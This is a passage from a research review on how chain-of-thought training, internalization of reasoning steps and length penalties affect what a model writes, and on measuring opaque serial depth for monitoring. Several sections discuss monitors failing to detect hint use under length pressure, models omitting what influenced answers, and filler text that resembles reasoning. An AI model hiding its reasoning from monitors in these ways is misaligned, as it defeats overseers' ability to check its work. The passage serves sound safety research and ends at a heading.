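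Unpredictable repetition was especially harmful. Alberghi and colleagues also made traces in which the program randomly discarded finished steps and had to redo them later. A model trained on these traces got stuck in loops when it always chose the most likely token. It wrote 231 steps on average, compared with 65 in its training data, and found the cheapest path only 18 percent of the time. Choosing tokens with some randomness shortened its traces to 74 steps and raised its accuracy to 81 percent.

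The task was artificial and the network very shallow, so other problems and larger models may favour a different order. Still, the study gives a reason not to assume that the shortest correct trace makes the best training data.

### How much a model has to change to learn a trace

In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure that would predict which style of reasoning teaches best. They used a task's intrinsic dimensionality, which is the smallest number of parameters a model has to train to reach a given accuracy. They kept the model and questions the same and varied only the style of the solutions in the training data.

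To vary the number of trained parameters, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a correction of adjustable size. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on school mathematics problems in 14 styles, repeating the training with 20 or 30 different correction sizes. For the larger model, they recorded the smallest correction that reached 63 percent accuracy on the training questions. The table gives some of the results for that model, with accuracy averaged over six test sets, most of them harder or deliberately confusing variants of the training problems.

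| Style of the training solutions | Average length in tokens | Parameters needed, in millions | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 9 | 5,246 | 7.2 |
| Equations with few words | 43 | 533 | 22.1 |
| One or two sentences | 94 | 3.9 | 32.6 |
| One or two sentences plus eight irrelevant steps | 879 | 1,969 | 11.7 |
| Full solutions by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model | 222 | 2.1 | 42.0 |
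| Full solutions by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 651 | 2.6 | 39.4 |
| Python code that the model has to work through itself | 388 | 1.5 | 38.9 |
| Python code that a computer runs | 189 | 1.5 | 46.2 |

The count can exceed the model's 4 billion parameters because LoRA trains two matrices for each weight matrix it corrects. Across all 14 styles, the ranking by parameters needed closely matched the ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.93 for the larger model and 0.75 for the smaller one. The correlations between length and accuracy were only 0.31 and 0.24.

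The 0.93 match is less impressive than it looks. A model that can barely fit the training questions is unlikely to do well on new ones, so the measure easily separates styles that work from styles that don't, but it is less useful for comparing the good ones. Both kinds of Python code need 1.5 million parameters, but their accuracy differs by seven points, probably because a computer makes no arithmetic mistakes.

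A measure that needs less compute, how improbable each token of the solutions is under the model before training, did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.63. This agrees with Alberghi and colleagues' findings on next-token confidence. Both studies suggest that a good trace consists of steps the particular learner can easily predict. The results for very terse solutions show that the steps also have to be small enough, as in the earlier theory of Wies and colleagues.

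For some tasks, training works best without reasoning traces. On puzzles that involved rotating coloured cubes, continuing number sequences and counting rectangles, the larger model scored 49.8 percent when trained on answers alone and 38.8 percent when trained on full solutions.

### Traces from the wrong problem

If a trace teaches a method, replacing it with the trace of an unrelated problem should make the training fail. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with a log of the search algorithm A* and a correct route. A* repeatedly explores the square that looks most promising, given the distance already covered and an estimate of the distance left. Its log has a fixed format, so a program can check every step.

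A second dataset had the same mazes and routes, but the logs were shuffled among them. A model trained on it learned to write a well-formed log of some other maze, followed by the route through the maze it was given.

| Mazes in training | Mazes in the test | Trained on routes only | Trained with correct logs | Trained with swapped logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
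| Corridors without loops | Open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same type | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Open caves | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Training on the swapped logs worked at least as well as training on the correct ones in all four cases, and sometimes far better. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the logs, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the proportion swapped approached 100 percent. They conclude that it matters more for the logs to be consistent than to be meaningful.

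The experiment doesn't show what the irrelevant log contributes. Models trained only on routes also wrote their answers one move at a time but nearly always failed, so the answer's own tokens can't be the whole explanation. The log might help because it gives the network thousands of additional forward passes, or because it provides extra practice with the geometry of the grid.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, reports different results. It used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the intestine), and the number of manatees in each salt marsh is three more than that. Each sentence of the trace works out one quantity, and a program can check whether it uses the right earlier quantities. The models had 124 million parameters and trained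 on problems of up to 15 operations.

| Training traces | Accuracy on problems with up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

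Here the swapped traces were no better than no trace. Both models did well on short problems, which a network of this size can evidently solve in a single pass. On long ones they did little better than a program that always answers zero, which would be right about 15 percent of the time. Correct traces made a large difference on these long problems, where a single pass should be insufficient. The maze result therefore doesn't show that the content of a trace never matters.

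Training on lightly scrambled traces worked as well as training on correct ones, although none of the resulting model's traces passed the checker. The scrambling affected only the beginning of each trace, about a fifth of the tokens. The checker rejects a trace if even one sentence is unreadable, so a model can score zero whether its traces are mostly sound or unrelated to the problem.

The models trained only on correct traces also produced invalid ones. The share of correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5 percent with 15 operations to 31.6 percent with 23. About half of these invalid traces had no format or arithmetic errors but used the wrong quantities, so checking only the arithmetic would have missed the mistake. Puduppully and colleagues point out that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful computation inside the network, and that they did not measure whether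 the traces were faithful.

Training data can also determine features of the text that look like intelligence. Earlier researchers noticed that iGSM models calculate only the quantities a question requires, and took this as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, only 40 percent of its traces avoided unnecessary calculations, compared with 99.9 percent for a model trained on the usual data.

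### Which errors a learner tolerates

Experiments with pretrained models help show which kinds of error matter. Li, Cao and colleagues damaged 4,618 correct solutions in various ways before training a 32-billion-parameter model on them. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
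| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Steps from other solutions inserted throughout | 44.5% |

Wrong numbers in the training data did little harm until all of them were wrong, but putting the steps in the wrong order removed the whole benefit of the training. Differences of a few points mean little, because one question on the AIME test is worth 3.3 points. *Shape of Thought* (2025) similarly found that training on a stronger model's solutions can work better than training on correct solutions written by people, even when the model's final answers are wrong.

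Prasad and colleagues found that incorrect solutions did much more harm. When half of the full solutions in their training data led to wrong answers, accuracy fell from 42.0 to 29.2 percent, and the number of parameters needed rose about 125-fold. The results may differ because of what the models already knew. The 32-billion-parameter model was already good at mathematics and mainly had to learn to reason at length, which an incorrect solution can still demonstrate. The 4-billion-parameter model had more to learn about how to solve the problems.

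A trace and its final answer are often wrong together, which makes it hard to tell which error harms the trained model. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) separates the two errors using 361 training configurations, some of which pair a correct trace with a wrong answer or the reverse. As the title indicates, later reinforcement learning can repair a model trained on corrupted examples.

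Making a model's answers more accurate doesn't necessarily make its reasoning text more valid. Valmeekam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model they had trained on correct logs of mazes with random walls. On those mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of correct routes with a valid log fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. On corridor mazes, that share stayed at about 98 percent.

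Tokens carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next, and *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes this role from what the tokens mean when read as English. The network may depend on a token without using its ordinary meaning. On this view, the benefit of training on traces is not evidence that the model uses the text in the sense a reader would understand.

### Problems longer than the training data

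Models trained on traces generalize less reliably than a person who has learned to add column by column and can then add numbers of any length. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another maze model on 50,000 problems whose A* logs had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens, and tested it on problems with shorter and longer logs.

| Length of the correct log in tokens | Correct routes | Correct routes that had a valid log |
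|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

One cause is that errors build up once teacher forcing ends and the model has to continue from its own tokens. Training loss doesn't reveal this problem. *ChainSearch* (2026) describes a model that learned to combine numbers into an expression with a given value. Its traces contained arithmetic errors, inconsistent states and repeated operations even though its loss was stable. The final model, which was first trained on the structure of valid traces, solved 71 percent of the problems. A written trace also has no built-in check that one state follows from another, as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

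Accumulated errors don't fully explain the maze results. Suppose every token had the same small chance of making the answer wrong. If a typical problem in the training range needs 2,250 tokens, a success rate of 67.8 percent on those problems would imply roughly 90 percent on the shortest problems and 48 percent on the longest. The model did worse than that on both, which suggests that it had learned a procedure suited to the lengths in its training data.

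The length of the model's reasoning also reflected difficulty only on familiar problems. On corridor mazes like those in training, its logs were longer for harder mazes, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On mazes with random walls, the correlation was 0.02. Many attempts reached the 32,000-token limit without producing a route.

Training on longer problems can extend the range of lengths a model can solve. When Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums to the later rounds of training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had never seen sums of that length. But this requires correct traces, or at least correct answers, for the longer training problems.

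### Tasks without an algorithm

For many tasks, nobody can write a program that logs the steps. Filtering a model's own attempts doesn't require such a program, but it works only if the answer can be checked and the model sometimes gets it right. Zelikman and colleagues could not get the method started with GPT-2, even on arithmetic, because the model was too weak. They also left open how to filter out bad reasoning on tasks with few possible answers, where a model is often right by luck.

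Chain-of-thought data is difficult to make for alignment research, the subject of Cirstea's proposal, because the field has no general algorithm whose steps could be logged, and many of its questions have no agreed answer to filter attempts against. The remaining sources are human writers, whose work is slow and expensive, and stronger models. A stronger model's traces could teach a smaller one to work in longer written steps, but someone would still have to judge whether the research in them was good.

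## Training that lengthens or shortens the written reasoning

Developers can train a model to write more or fewer reasoning steps, as well as shape what those steps contain. The network keeps the same layers, but the share of the work done in them rather than in the written text changes. Most such training shortens the text, because every token takes time and computing power. A few alignment researchers have tried to lengthen it.

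### Stopping early on easy tokens

The simplest way to get more reasoning into the text is to train a smaller model to write more. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* (Viswanathan, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) considers this option and argues that it would take too much compute, because improving a model's ability through reinforcement learning takes far more compute than doing so through pretraining. A small model that writes everything out would therefore need more compute to train than an equally capable larger one. Layers also do some work more efficiently than text does, such as recalling facts, which benefits little from a chain of thought.

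Their alternative, developed in a Geodesic Research stream of the MARS 3.0 mentorship programme, keeps the large model but lets it stop partway through a forward pass. Training shapes each forward pass to help with later tokens as well as the next one, so when the next token is easy to predict, the remaining layers can do hidden computation for later tokens. Viswanathan and colleagues expect that a model without this spare capacity would have to write down more of its reasoning.

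A small exit head after every fifth layer reads the network's activations and outputs a probability of stopping. If a 28-layer network stops at layer 20, the activations at that position pass unchanged through the last eight layers and are then converted into a token. Training adjusts only the exit heads and LoRA adapters.

The first stage of training teaches the network when stopping is harmless. The researchers convert the numbers at each layer into next-token probabilities and measure their divergence D from the final layer's probabilities, which is 0 if the two are identical. The target probability of stopping at a layer, for a network that has not stopped earlier, is

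s = 2(1 − σ(cD)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and c is a setting that controls how cautious the network should be. With D = 0, the network should always stop. With D = 1, the probability is 54 percent if c is 1, but less than 4 percent if c is 4.

The test of this stage used a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. GPT-5 graded the coherence of the text from 1 to 10.

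| Setting c | Coherence | Tokens that stopped early | Layers saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 59% | 22.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 49% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 7.5 | 47% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 8.5 | 37% | 4.6% |
| Unmodified model | 8.9 | 0% | 0% |

At c = 1, nearly half the tokens stopped early, but they skipped only about four of the 28 layers on average. Larger savings made the text incoherent.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning to push the exits earlier. Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*. The reward is

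task reward − λ × (average exit layer) − β × (divergence from the original model),

where λ determines how much accuracy the developer will give up for earlier exits. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on stories that test whether it can keep track of what the characters believe. Accuracy rose from 47 percent to between 55 and 60 percent, while the share of layers used fell from 98 to about 95 percent. Reinforcement learning on the task might have raised accuracy without the penalty, so the increase is not evidence that stopping early helps. The model mostly learned to skip the end of the stack on every token, and it stopped sooner on a few very predictable ones, such as "-talk" in "walkie-talkie".

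Using one fewer layer in 20 leaves nearly all the hidden capacity in place, and Pavlova and colleagues did not test whether the text became more informative. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that a model might settle on an answer in its first layers and then write filler that resembles reasoning. The reward could encourage such filler, because it penalizes the average exit layer and a model can lower that average by adding words that are easy to predict. The network can also still use every layer on any token where the extra computation is worth the penalty, which might include the tokens that overseers care about most.

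### Removing the written steps a few at a time

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) shortened the written reasoning by first training a model to write out its steps and then gradually deleting those steps from the training data. Their example is 12 × 34, which the model works out as 12 × 4 = 48 plus 12 × 30 = 360. With the digits reversed, as in their data, the steps are "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer is "8 0 4". The next version of the data omits the 8, the one after also omits the 4, and so on until the model has to write "8 0 4" straight after the question.

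Each deletion suddenly changes what the model has to predict, which can ruin the training. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimizer's running statistics on the gradients after every deletion. About 2 percent of the time, they also removed more tokens than scheduled, to give the model some practice with the next stage. Removing 8 tokens per pass through the data worked for seven-digit numbers, but removing 16 did not. Deleting from the end of the chain worked much worse than deleting from the beginning. They suspect that the network can spread the early steps over all the positions of the question, but has to fit the late steps into the few positions just before the answer.

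They used GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 117 million parameters.

| Digits in each number | Tokens in the full chain | Accuracy with the chain | Trained on answers only | After removing the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

For nine-digit numbers, the final model was 11 times faster than the one that wrote out its steps. With 11 digits, the model could not internalize the whole chain, but a version that had internalized part of it was still right more than 70 percent of the time and ran four times as fast as the model that wrote out the full chain. Training was also unreliable. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random seed, and only one succeeded.

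On GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 68 percent with written steps, 38 percent when trained on answers only and 51 percent after internalization. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, hardly benefited from internalization, scoring 74, 28 and 31 percent under the same three conditions. The chains for these problems typically had only about 20 tokens, so length alone doesn't determine how hard a chain is to internalize. Multiplication always follows the same procedure, while each word problem needs its own sequence of operations.

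### Internalization in newer reasoning models

Reasoning models write much longer chains, so removing a few tokens at a time takes a lot of compute. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) used a schedule that removes 16 tokens per stage until 128 remain, then 8 per stage, with 16 passes through the data at each stage. For a chain that starts at 256 tokens, this schedule takes 368 passes.

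*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) avoids the schedule by using two copies of the same model. The teacher receives the problem and the first part of a correct reasoning trace. The student receives only the problem and writes a response. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities at each point in that response towards the teacher's. The student thus learns to continue as if it had already done the first part of the reasoning.

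On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 94 percent with about 2,300 tokens of reasoning and solution. A student model trained to internalize the entire reasoning trace still wrote out a solution, and scored 92 percent with about an eighth as many tokens. Before this training, the same model scored 86 percent with about 260 tokens in its non-thinking mode, so the training added about six points at nearly the same length.

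The results were very different on graph colouring, where the task is to assign colours to the points of a graph so that no two linked points match. The teacher solved 92 percent of the problems with about 6,000 tokens. Students that absorbed between 30 and 70 percent of the trace did slightly better than the teacher while using roughly half to two thirds as many tokens. A student that absorbed all of it solved only 12 percent, down from 29 percent before training.

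Kalwar and colleagues conclude that full internalization is not feasible for graph colouring, but in another of their experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on problems and solutions, without any trace, reached 88.7 percent accuracy on graphs like those in training. Accuracy fell to between 11 and 26 percent on harder graphs that needed six colours. A single model can evidently learn to give the solution directly for familiar graphs, but this ability does not carry over to harder ones.

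Partial internalization also affects how the remaining text reads. Kalwar and colleagues observed that the students' traces seemed disconnected, as if they began in the middle of the reasoning. A reader would see genuine steps but not the considerations that led to them.

### How a few layers can absorb many steps

Written text lists steps one after another, even when they don't depend on each other. In multiplication, the partial products are independent, so a network can compute them at the same time. Multiplication therefore doesn't require a 12-layer network to carry out 246 dependent steps in one pass, which it couldn't do.

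In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved that training can find such a parallel method for parity. The model starts by writing out a tree of two-bit parities. Training then removes one level of the tree at a time from the written output, and another layer learns to compute each removed level. For 16 relevant bits, four layers replace 15 written steps. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the input length. The proof covers a simplified transformer with a built-in operation for combining two bits and an attention pattern that already reflects the levels of the tree. Padding tokens remain in place of the deleted steps.

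In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found similar shortcuts in trained networks. Transformers with only four layers absorbed chains of 15 to 25 steps, mostly for counting modulo a fixed number. For a given number of parameters, wide networks absorbed the steps better than deep ones, which is evidence against each written step simply moving into its own layer. By contrast, width helped little in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments on composing permutations, but their lists were often longer and the order of the permutations mattered.

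The shortcuts were less robust than the written procedure. As the networks left more steps unwritten, their accuracy fell on inputs from a different distribution. Kalwar and colleagues' fine-tuned model similarly lost accuracy on harder graphs.

Internalization therefore hides steps without changing the architecture's limits. The network has 12 layers whether it writes 246 tokens or none, so its opaque serial depth stays the same. That depth limits how much serial computation the model can do between written tokens, and a model that writes out simple steps uses far less than the limit. Training can make it use more without looping the layers or feeding hidden states back into the network. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their models lose their interpretable steps, and suggest using probes to look for them inside the network.

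### Paying a model to be brief

Companies that want cheaper answers can use reinforcement learning with a reward that falls as the response gets longer, instead of deleting particular steps. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a simple version in which a correct answer receives a reward of 1 minus a small penalty per token, and a wrong answer receives 0.

A carelessly set length penalty makes a model worse. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment in which Llama-3.2-1B lost 0.005 points for every token. Its average GSM8K response shrank from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. The average reward still rose, because the model gained 0.245 points by using 49 fewer tokens and lost only 0.183 through lower accuracy.

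More careful methods cut length without this loss. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 42.3 percent accuracy on six tests, using about 10,000 tokens per answer. A penalty on the whole response halved the length and left accuracy nearly unchanged, at 42.6 percent. Rewarding individual steps and adapting the penalty to them raised accuracy to 46.5 percent with fewer than 4,400 tokens. Much of the original text was evidently unnecessary.

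It might still have been useful to a reader. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with three kinds of length pressure: a fixed cutoff, a target length stated in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. With three target lengths, this gave 15 combinations.

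The faithfulness score measured how much a model's chain of thought helped other models predict that model's answer to a similar question. If predictions are right 70 percent of the time without the text and 79 percent with it, the text has closed 30 percent of the gap to perfect prediction. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases, mainly because the trained models had become less consistent. One model originally predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else. After training, it also predicted diabetes about half the time for prediabetic patients. Its text still named glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Changes in length were a poor predictor of changes in the score, and in one case the text became 65 percent shorter while the score rose.

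Monitorability declined less. When a user's opinions swayed the answer, a monitor could still detect this in texts up to 70 percent shorter. Misleading hints in medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain option, became much harder to detect under the tightest length target. Under that target, one model did not mention the hint 40 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent before training. Another still mentioned the colleagues' opinion but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on medical grounds. The loss of monitorability depended on how much training had shortened a model's usual text, not on how many tokens remained.

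### Fewer tokens, same words

A model can write the same text in fewer tokens. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) gave models single tokens for phrases the models often use when reasoning, such as "Let me try". Once a model has begun such a phrase, the rest is almost certain, so generating it token by token wastes forward passes.

The researchers collected each model's own reasoning traces, merged frequent token sequences into single tokens, and added the 250 most common to the vocabulary as supertokens. Each supertoken started as the average of the tokens it replaced, and the model then learned to use it through fine-tuning. The results in the table are averages over five mathematics tests.

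| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 64.2% | 10,046 | 9,379 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.7% | 73.0% | 11,638 | 10,910 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 56.4% | 55.9% | 6,541 | 5,789 |

The traces became 8.1 percent shorter on average. Zhao and colleagues checked whether accuracy stayed within two points of the original for each model on each test. Of the 15 comparisons, 3 passed, 11 were inconclusive and 1 showed a real loss. Many of the inconclusive ones involved the small AIME tests. The loss was on the MATH-500 test, where the DeepSeek model fell from 78.1 to 74.8 percent. The same fine-tuning without supertokens lowered its score to 75.2 percent, so the supertokens probably caused little of the drop.

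Methods that drop or rewrite parts of the reasoning reportedly reduce its length by 20 to 73 percent, mostly on short chains. Zhao and colleagues report that one such method lost more than 20 points of accuracy on long chains. Supertokens give much smaller reductions, but people can still read every word.

### Do better models take larger unwritten jumps?

One critic of chain-of-thought monitoring argues that models will leave out more and more steps as they improve. If a model can go directly from one written step to a much later one, writing out the steps between them wastes tokens. Training for efficiency would then remove those steps, and the remaining text would be too sparse to show how the model reached its answer. Eventually, models might do all their reasoning in hidden states.

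The internalization experiments show that such jumps are possible, but the critic's evidence that they are growing is weak. Part of it comes from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answering one multiple-choice question about anatomy. When a black square marked the correct option, the model gave the same answer with about 40 percent fewer tokens and never mentioned the square. This shows that a model can fail to mention something that influenced its answer, but it is weak evidence about jumps in reasoning, because the square made the reasoning unnecessary.

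The critic also cut off the model's original chain at different sentences and let the model continue from there. The answer stayed the same, and the new chains were usually shorter. But the model could write any missing step again, and it could already answer the question. The test would be more informative on a problem that the model can't solve without its chain of thought.

The evidence about leading models is a late-2025 comparison in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 matched the smaller Sonnet 4.5 on a programming test using 76 percent fewer tokens. Opus may have made larger jumps between written steps, or it may have made fewer false starts, repeated itself less or written shorter code. The models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of progress over time.

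Broader studies confirm that chains of thought contain a lot of text the model doesn't need. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that, in five models' mathematical reasoning, each chain could be divided into steps the model needed to reach the correct answer and steps it didn't. The text alone was not enough to tell them apart accurately, but the models' internal activations were more informative. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to detect when a model had settled on its final answer but kept writing. Stopping at that point saved up to 68 percent of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

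If a model drops text that it would have written after settling on an answer, the jumps between its steps don't get any larger. Token counts therefore can't show whether the jumps have grown. A more direct test is how much a model can solve when it isn't allowed to write any steps, and OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra gives the critic a stronger case on that test.

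## Measuring how much reasoning can happen between written tokens

Researchers can measure how much a model can work out before writing anything down by studying either its design or its behaviour. From the design, they can calculate how many operations can run in sequence between one readable token and the next. Developers know the design before training, so they could use this figure when deciding what to build. To measure behaviour, researchers make a trained model answer questions without writing any steps and find the hardest ones it can still get right.

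### The longest path between readable tokens

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the network as a circuit of simple gates and measure its depth by counting the gates on the longest path through it. One gate can add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller of them, or apply a function such as a square root to a single number. Counting gates avoids having to decide what a layer is, which isn't always clear. For example, a normalization step, which rescales a list of numbers, could be a layer of its own or part of another.

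Each gate takes at most two inputs, so the circuit has to add n numbers in pairs, which takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps. The paper's worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiplying by weights | Adding up | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
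| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, it would rise only to 25, although the number of weights between the two layers would grow from 16 to more than a million. Depth therefore measures serial computation and is largely unaffected by the amount of parallel work.

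Brown-Cohen and colleagues join the circuits of all the forward passes into one and mark the points that people can read, which for an ordinary language model are the prompt and every written token. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one marked point to the next. A model that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out a computation 10,000 passes long, but its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass because every path ends at the next token.

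Depth is formally defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network, using a number of gates polynomial in the number of weights. Without this limit on gates, a table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit is intractable in general, so researchers construct one circuit and count its steps, which gives an upper bound on the depth. The depth is itself only a limit on what the network could do, and a trained network may not use all of it.

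### From 1 billion to 27 billion parameters

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, using the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Layers | Longest text in tokens | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | about 32,000 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 128,000 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 128,000 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 128,000 | 11,662 |

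The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Text length affects depth even less. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8·log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the text adds eight steps because only four layers attend to the whole text, and each contains two sums over all T positions. The other 22 layers attend to just the last 512 tokens.

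For a transformer with L layers and D numbers per token, the depth is

O(L(log T + log D)),

which means that it grows no faster than this expression, up to a constant factor. The number of layers is the only quantity outside a logarithm, so counting layers gives a good first estimate despite its vagueness.

Counting by hand can take several hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that produces a bound in seconds, though it overestimates the hand-calculated figures by about 28 percent. They used it to compare Gemma 3 12B with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks and each token passes through only a few of them. Both models use 11 to 12 billion parameters per token, but the program gave a depth of 4,096 for the mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma. They concluded that mixture-of-experts designs probably reduce depth.

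The mixture-of-experts model also has fewer layers than Gemma, 28 instead of 48, and its depth was calculated for a text of 512 tokens instead of 128,000. By the hand-calculated formula, shortening Gemma's text to 512 tokens would lower its depth by only about 2 percent. The number of layers matters far more, since scaling Gemma's depth of 11,268 down to 28 layers gives about 6,600, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap.

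Some of the rest could come from the mixture-of-experts model's narrower layers, or from normalization steps that Gemma has and a plainer design might lack. Those normalization steps account for about 50 of the roughly 180 steps in each Gemma layer. The experts in a layer run in parallel, so they make a model shallower only if its developer adds experts instead of layers.

### Which tokens count as readable

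The calculation depends on which points someone marks as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "readable" has no precise definition. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a point's contents. Another option is to consider what training has optimized those contents to do. A network trained to predict human writing should use words in roughly their usual senses, because that helps it predict the text. This argument weakens as reinforcement learning increasingly rewards tokens for being useful to the network.

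In September 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, turned the second idea into a rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They call their measure NLS depth. It is the longest path that doesn't pass through a point "rooted" in natural language, and a point has to meet these conditions to qualify:

- Pre-training taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, which may include code or images as well as prose.
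- The model outputs only tokens that got their meaning from that training, so hidden numbers, newly invented symbols and blends of several tokens don't qualify.
- Developers haven't retrained the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data, such as a network's internal numbers.
- Training doesn't pass gradients back through the tokens as if they were adjustable numbers.

Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning don't violate these conditions. Developers can therefore calculate NLS depth before training, from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned use. But NLS depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning later turns the model's chain of thought into gibberish.

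The Redwood researchers considered requiring the chain of thought to stay legible. They decided against it because developers couldn't know before training whether it would, and would have a reason to train it to look like clean English, possibly making it less faithful. They also considered requiring a model to perform equally well when another system paraphrases its reasoning, but developers can't check that before training either. This requirement would reveal whether the model relies on anything besides the ordinary meaning of the words.

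### Counting one model by hand

NLS depth also uses more powerful gates. Any function that turns two 32-bit values into one counts as a single step, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers per token and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, 1,152 numbers per token and a maximum text length of 32,768 tokens. The logarithms, rounded up, are 11 and 15, so its NLS depth is about

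26 × (4 × 11 + 15 + 17) = 26 × 76 = 1,976.

The Redwood researchers' detailed count is 1,954 steps: 73 for each of the 22 layers that attend only to nearby text, 79 for each of the four that attend to the whole text, and 32 for choosing the output token. The formula comes close partly by luck. It overcounts the 22 layers by treating them as if they attended to the whole text, but it slightly undercounts the other four and leaves out the output step.

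Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for the same network was 4,490. The new figure is less than half that, mainly because a single gate can now multiply two of the network's internal values by their weights, add the results and apply a ReLU, which takes three steps in the earlier count. Gemma's internal values are also only 16 bits long, so two of them fit into each 32-bit input.

The ratio between two models' depths depends much less on the choice of gates. Gemma 3 27B is 2.6 times as deep as the 1B model in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculation and 2.7 times as deep by the Redwood formula. For models with secret designs, the Redwood researchers recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, counting both the same way.

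### The depth of current models

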